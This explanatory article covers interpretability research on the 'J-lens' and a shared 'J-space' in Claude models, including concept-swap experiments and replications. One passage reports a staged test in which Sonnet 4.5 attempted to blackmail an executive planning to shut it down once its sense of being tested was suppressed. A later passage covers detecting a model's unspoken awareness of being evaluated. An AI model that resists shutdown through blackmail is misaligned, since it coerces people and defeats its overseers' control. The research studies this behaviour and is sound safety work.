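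Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the difference between a trained predictor and a derivative in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of invited reviews. A trained predictor picks up everything that tends to follow from a concept, including conclusions that later layers have not yet computed. A derivative describes a change too small to trigger those later computations, so it stays closer to what the stream contains now.

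On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens recovered the steps better than either alternative, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets. On multi-step prompts, removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate step changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which is not its purpose.

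### How far directions turn

The logit lens uses the same vector for a token at every layer, so the cosine between that vector and the token's J-lens vector measures how closely the layer's direction for the token matches the output direction. In Sonnet 4.5, the average cosine was near zero in the first third of the model, rose to about 0.7 between layers 38 and 58, and approached 1 in the last few layers.

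A cosine of 0.7 means that about half of a vector's squared length lies along the output direction. Midway through the model, a token's direction is clearly related to its final direction but far from identical to it. This fits the fact that the logit lens has recovered only some of the content in these layers.

The near-zero value in early layers is harder to interpret. The J-lens vectors there are concentrated in a small subspace, and their readouts are mostly noise. In the same layers, the tuned lens's vectors have a cosine of about 0.9 with the logit lens's, but its readouts are no more informative about the input. The J-lens and tuned lens therefore give different results for the first third of the model, and we can't tell from either whether word-like features exist there in other directions or haven't formed yet.

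### Why the J-space is not a subspace

The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors may together span the whole stream. If they do, their span is not a distinct subspace, and every activation can be written as a linear combination of them in many ways.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore add two conditions. The J-space is the set of points that can be written as a weighted sum of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. Suppose the J-lens vectors in a plane are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and only one may be active at a time. The J-space is then three half-lines from the origin. The vectors span the plane, but the J-space doesn't contain (1, 1), the sum of the first two, or (−1, 0), the negative of the first. A subspace containing the first two vectors would also contain both of these points, so the J-space isn't a subspace.

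If up to k vectors may be active, the half-lines become k-dimensional cones, one for each choice of k vectors. The J-space has no dimensions of its own, unlike the orthogonal blocks that Huang and Hahn look for. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space, and the rest of the activation is the remainder. The researchers find this component with a search algorithm that has to choose among overlapping vectors, so the result is approximate.

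### A small share of the stream

Gurnee and colleagues place the J-space's working range between about layer 38 and layer 92. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers mostly show the next token. Within the range, a concept often stays at the top of the readout over several neighbouring tokens.

Those measures all depend on the lens, so the researchers also looked for a change at layer 38 without using the lens. They blended the input embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and recorded where the residual stream fell on the line between its values for the two unblended names. In early layers, its position changed smoothly with the blend. From around layer 38, it stayed near one end until the blend reached a threshold, then switched sharply to the other. The model's processing seems to change at this depth, although the test doesn't show that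 the earlier layers contain nothing the model could put into words.

About 25 J-lens vectors were active at a typical position in the working range. To get this count, the researchers added vectors to a reconstruction of the stream until the next one improved it less than random directions did. These vectors accounted for at most 10% of the stream's variance beyond what random directions explained.

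But many vectors can together represent one category, so 25 vectors are not 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were among the top 25 tokens at any layer in the range, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words appeared within the first few items, before the model had reached most of them.

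### Connections to the rest of the model

J-lens vectors connect to other components unusually strongly. Gurnee and colleagues fed unit vectors into the next MLP layer and measured the size of its output, using random directions as a baseline. In the working range, the response to J-lens vectors rose to about ten times the baseline, while the response to the directions that individual neurons write stayed close to it.

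They also sorted sparse autoencoder features into six equal groups by how concentrated each feature's J-lens readout was on a few tokens, then found the feature that best matched each neuron's input weights. If the matches were spread evenly, each group would get 17% of them. The group with the most concentrated readouts got up to 42%, and the group with the most diffuse ones got 6%. Output weights showed the same order, but the effect peaked in later layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the difference in connections as about a hundredfold in some parts of the network.

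The next layer's strong response is partly a result of the method itself. A token's J-lens vector is Jᵀu, where u is the token's output direction, and multiplying by Jᵀ favours directions that later layers amplify. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) similarly shows that the lens gives more weight to directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across positions. The match with earlier neurons' output weights is stronger evidence, because the definition of J does not involve the layers before the one being read.

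Some attention heads also specialise in copying J-lens directions from one position to another. The researchers removed the top 1% of these heads in the working range. At the most affected layers, 67% of the original top 25 tokens remained in the readout, compared with 86% after removing random heads from the same layers. The most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. These heads affect the contents of the J-space much more than the immediate prediction.

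### A shared format instead of a private channel

In GPT-2's inhibition channel, a few heads write a position signal in their own one-dimensional subspaces, and particular mover heads read it. A J-lens vector works more like a common format, since many components can read "France" from the same direction, whichever component wrote it.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another. The vectors for "France" and "China" overlap, so the researchers first solved for the two coordinates that best describe the stream in terms of both vectors, then swapped the coordinates. If the coordinate is 3 for "France" and 0.5 for "China", the edit subtracts 2.5 times the "France" vector and adds 2.5 times the "China" vector. The part of the stream orthogonal to both vectors stays the same.

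After this edit, Sonnet 4.5 gave Beijing as the capital of France, Chinese as its language and Asia as its continent. If each question relied on its own copy of the country in a separate subspace, one edit would not have changed all three answers.

Across 192 swaps covering 16 kinds of question, the expected new answer became the model's top answer in 76 cases, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases for questions about countries and in none for questions about numbers. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout, so the model may represent small numbers in a form that the lens misses.

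The lens would also tend to miss private channels. A signal that one head sends to another only in certain contexts adds little to an average over all contexts, and a meaning such as "the second name in the sentence" has no token of its own. Nanda similarly expects that a concept may not use the shared direction if only one circuit writes it and only one reads it.

### Swapping a step of reasoning

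For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the readout of the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changes Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step prompts, swaps like this produced the answer that fits the new word in 54% of cases in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

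Swapping the animal, which is the middle step, took effect earlier than swapping the number, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the vector for "spider" simply contained part of the vector for "8", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

A successful edit doesn't prove that the model normally uses the edited direction, as the patching illusion in GPT-2 showed. Gurnee and colleagues therefore derived a direction for each middle step without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the step. They split this direction into a J-space component and a remainder, with the J-space component holding 10 to 15% of the variance. Over 90 prompts, swapping the J-space component gave the matching answer 61% of the time, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors. Swapping the remainder gave it 28% of the time, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant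 J-space coordinates at their original values. This is the best evidence that the model relies on the J-space for such steps, because the direction was derived without the lens and the larger remainder served as a control.

A similar experiment on what the model reports is less conclusive. The model chose an item from a category and then named it. Swapping the J-space component put a different item among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. But the researchers rescaled both parts to the same length. The J-space component naturally holds only 6 to 7% of the variance, so rescaling made it almost four times as strong relative to the remainder as it normally is. The experiment shows that the J-space component has more effect for its size, but not how much each part contributes at its natural strength.

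### What still works without the J-space

The model can use a fact without reading it from the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made it name French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width without character counts appearing in the readout, though they appeared when the researchers asked the model for them.

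Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for tokens that the model was likely to output next. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Performance on summarising, translating and writing sonnets fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, probably because the text then held the intermediate results.

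The researchers conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning but not automatic processing. However, the tasks the model could still do mostly let it choose between given options or copy from the text, while most of those it did worse on required it to produce its own answer, so the experiment can't fully separate reasoning from open-ended recall and writing. The Spanish test is less confounded because all its tasks depended on the same fact.

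Suppressing selected words can also show how a model's assessment of its situation affects its behaviour. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It attempted this in none of 180 runs, and in 71% of runs it wrote that the scenario was a test. After the researchers suppressed "fake", "fictional" and related words in its J-space, that share fell to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. Nanda points out a simpler explanation for part of this effect. The edit may mainly stop the model from writing such words, and what it has written influences what it does next.

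### What the lens can't read

The J-lens can show only single tokens, so "blackmail" appears in the readout as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension, the template lens, from average activations just before a given word. It worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the answer without the intermediate steps. The J-lens readout is also just a list, so it may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them.

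Over 90% of the stream's variance lies outside the J-space, and the model does some computation there that a reader might expect to find inside. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the model's readouts show 21, 42 and 49 in the order of the calculation. But swapping "4" or "17" for another number in the J-space had almost no effect on the answer, so the first addition seems to happen outside it. If a concept doesn't appear in a readout, that is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't using it.

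*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobian's size, and argues that including the other pairs in the average adds mainly noise. It proposes averaging only over the strongest pairs. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses for open models, includes a variant that modifies how effects propagate back through the layers. This variant's readouts are cleaner in early layers, which suggests that some of the noise there comes from the J-lens rather than the model.

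### Replications in other models

Neuronpedia's public demonstration, *jacobian lens*, shows "spiders" at the top of a Qwen model's readout for the question about legs. More systematic tests have given mixed results. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 prompts. They reproduced the multilingual results and found that swaps weakly affected what the model reports. The working range was less distinct, with two or three overlapping bands. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because the replication had errors or the model is weaker.

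On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and that pairs such as France and Paris were related closely enough for one vector to stand in for the other. He accepts the paper's main claim that models store intermediate results in a readable form, but this replication doesn't confirm the swap experiment that supports it most directly.

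The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens may be small in some models. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) searched Minerva-7B for answers that the model represented but did not give. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, the J-lens found such answers on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. Elsewhere in the model, the gap was two or three prompts.

*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that on GPT-2, the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, even after the number of sequences used to fit it rose from 30 to 150. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worse at predicting Claude's output, so a low rank for the final answer doesn't by itself contradict their results. But on GPT-2 the J-lens also did worse on a second measure that was supposed to favour it, so the method may not transfer to small, older models.

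How well the lens detects a hidden state also depends on which words a researcher looks for. Gurnee and colleagues used only "fictional" and "simulation" to score Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. They measured accuracy as the probability that a positive case scores higher than a negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Accuracy reached 0.853, but the labels came from another interpretability method that may itself be wrong. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applied Anthropic's readout to a model built to study such awareness and got a median of 0.531 across four benchmarks. A longer word list raised the median to 0.717, though accuracy on one benchmark was still little better than chance.
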